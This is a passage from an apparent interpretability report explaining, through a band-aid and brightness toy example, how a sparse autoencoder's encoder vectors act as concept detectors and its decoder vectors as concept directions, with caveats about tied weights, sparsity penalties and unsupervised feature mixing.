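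We can write the band-aid example as a small autoencoder. A band-aid moves the activation along $d_1 = (1, 0)$, and brightness moves it along $d_2 = (1, 1)$. The encoder vectors $e_1 = (1, -1)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$ recover the two strengths exactly. For example, a bright photograph with a band-aid has activation (7, 5). The encoder gives 2 for the band-aid and 5 for brightness, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1) = (7, 5). The band-aid's encoder vector $e_1$ is the filter from the start of this report, and its decoder vector $d_1$ is the pattern.

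Fel and colleagues make the same division in their list of ways to find a concept in a model. They class the strength of a learned feature as a score for detecting a concept, and its decoder vector as an estimate of the concept's direction. An analyst steering with such a feature should therefore normally add the decoder vector, not the encoder vector.

The parallel has limits. Some autoencoders use the same vector for both jobs, which works well only if the features barely overlap. Training also penalises using many features at once, which can distort both vectors. And because no labels guide the training, a feature that responds to band-aids may also represent plasters, tape or skin colour, so its decoder vector need not match the shift a band-aid causes.
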